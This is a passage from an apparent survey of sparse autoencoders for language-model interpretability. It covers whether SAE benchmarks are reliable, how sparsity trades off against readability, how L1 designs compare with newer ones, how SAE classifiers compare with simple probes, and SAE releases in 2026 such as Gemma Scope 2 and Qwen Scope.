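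Some of the measures are unreliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of the suite's tests by repeating them with new random seeds, following SAEs through training and, where possible, using artificial data with known features. Two tests failed the audit. One measures whether switching off a few latents removes a bias from a classifier, such as treating all doctors as men. The other measures whether switching off the latents for one class leaves the classifiers for other classes intact. With 500 latents switched off, both scores fell during training, as if training made the SAEs worse.

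The most reliable test measured how well a few latents could detect concepts across 113 datasets, but even this test distinguished poorly between variants of one design. On several other measures, a different one of four similar SAEs scored best under each of three training seeds. Small improvements in a single SAEBench run are therefore weak evidence that a design is better.

### Readability at different sparsity levels

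Latents often become easier to describe as L0 falls. Karvonen and colleagues found this across their SAEs, and earlier researchers found the most interpretable latents at an L0 between 20 and 200. SAEs trained from different seeds also learn more similar latents at lower L0, at least in the TopK SAEs that Paulo and Belrose tested.

Concept detection with a few latents tends to be best at moderate sparsity. As L0 rises, reconstruction and the editing of single facts improve, and absorption becomes less common. Karvonen and colleagues recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise.

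The conflict probably arises because a latent that fires on a narrow set of inputs is easy to describe, whether or not that set corresponds to a unit in the model. The latent for "short" that absorbed part of "starts with S" is easy to label, but the obvious label omits the information it also carries about the first letter. Very sparse SAEs can also mix correlated features. Readability alone is therefore a poor way to choose λ.

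### Do L1 latents read better or worse?

The evidence doesn't show a clear difference in interpretability between L1 SAEs and their replacements. In the blinded study of gated SAEs, they were at most slightly easier to interpret than L1 SAEs. TopK SAEs did better on Gao and colleagues' token-pattern explanations, but in other tests TopK and JumpReLU SAEs had more latents that fire very often and are hard to interpret. Karvonen and colleagues note that automated description scores often don't distinguish between SAE designs.

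On other measures, the L1 SAE usually does worse. It scored below the newer designs on five of SAEBench's eight measures, but two of those five are the tests that failed Chanin's audit. The other three are preserving the model's predictions, avoiding absorption and editing single facts. L1 SAEs with an L0 above 200 were the best at detecting a concept from one latent. They are also the most reproducible. A researcher who needs accurate reconstructions has good reason to avoid L1, but one who wants to name latents and find them again in another run has less reason to.

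### Comparisons with simple probes

A latent that cleanly represents a concept should help detect that concept, especially when labelled examples are scarce. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page. They trained classifiers on up to 128 latents and compared them with five standard methods applied directly to the activations of Gemma-2-9B.

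Most of the comparisons simulated a practitioner who picks the method with the best validation score for each task. With plenty of data, the practitioner picked an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance on new data fell slightly. SAEs also had no average advantage when data was scarce or classes were unbalanced. When labels were wrong, a direct comparison with logistic regression showed no gain from SAEs. When the test data differed from the training data, for instance because the researchers had changed its language, SAE classifiers often did worse than logistic regression.

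These tasks start from a known concept and labelled examples, whereas the main attraction of an SAE is that it can suggest concepts nobody thought to label. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that SAEs may be useful for other tasks. They also tried tasks closer to discovery, such as finding spurious correlations and badly labelled data. SAEs found these problems, but so did simple methods.

Readable descriptions helped on two of the three tasks where the researchers used them to discard irrelevant latents. In one, which involved mentions of living rooms, a language model ranked eight latents by the relevance of their descriptions, placing a latent for living rooms first and one for scientific equipment last. Keeping only the top latent improved the classifier on the altered test data. This shows that descriptions can help people repair a classifier, though the SAE classifier had started out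 worse than the ordinary one.

This study used only JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, so it doesn't test L1 directly. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAE latents of every design detect concepts better than the same number of raw coordinates. The latents' advantage over neurons in the 2023 ratings is compatible with these results, because a probe can use any direction in the activations and is trained on labeled data.

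### Uses in 2026

Researchers initially hoped that SAEs might list every feature in a model, which could help check claims such as that the model will never lie. Current SAEs are unsuitable for this because their latents differ between seeds. Work published in 2025 and 2026 uses them for narrower purposes: suggesting what a model represents, choosing latents to edit or steer, tracing which components contribute to a behaviour, and comparing models before and after fine-tuning. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a few earlier cases in which SAEs outperformed other methods, including one where SAE latents helped identify and remove bias from a classifier.

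Developers also publish SAEs for others to use, including Google's Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen Scope, a 2026 collection for the Qwen models. Qwen Scope's title describes sparse features as "development tools". *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tested both collections. In Gemma Scope 2, the unexplained share of variance was typically about twice as high outside the dominant direction as in the total. In Qwen Scope it was about 99 times as high, but the two shares were almost equal when the researchers excluded extreme activations, as Qwen Scope's developers had done in training. Someone who applies Qwen Scope to unfiltered text could therefore greatly overestimate how much of the model's activity it explains.
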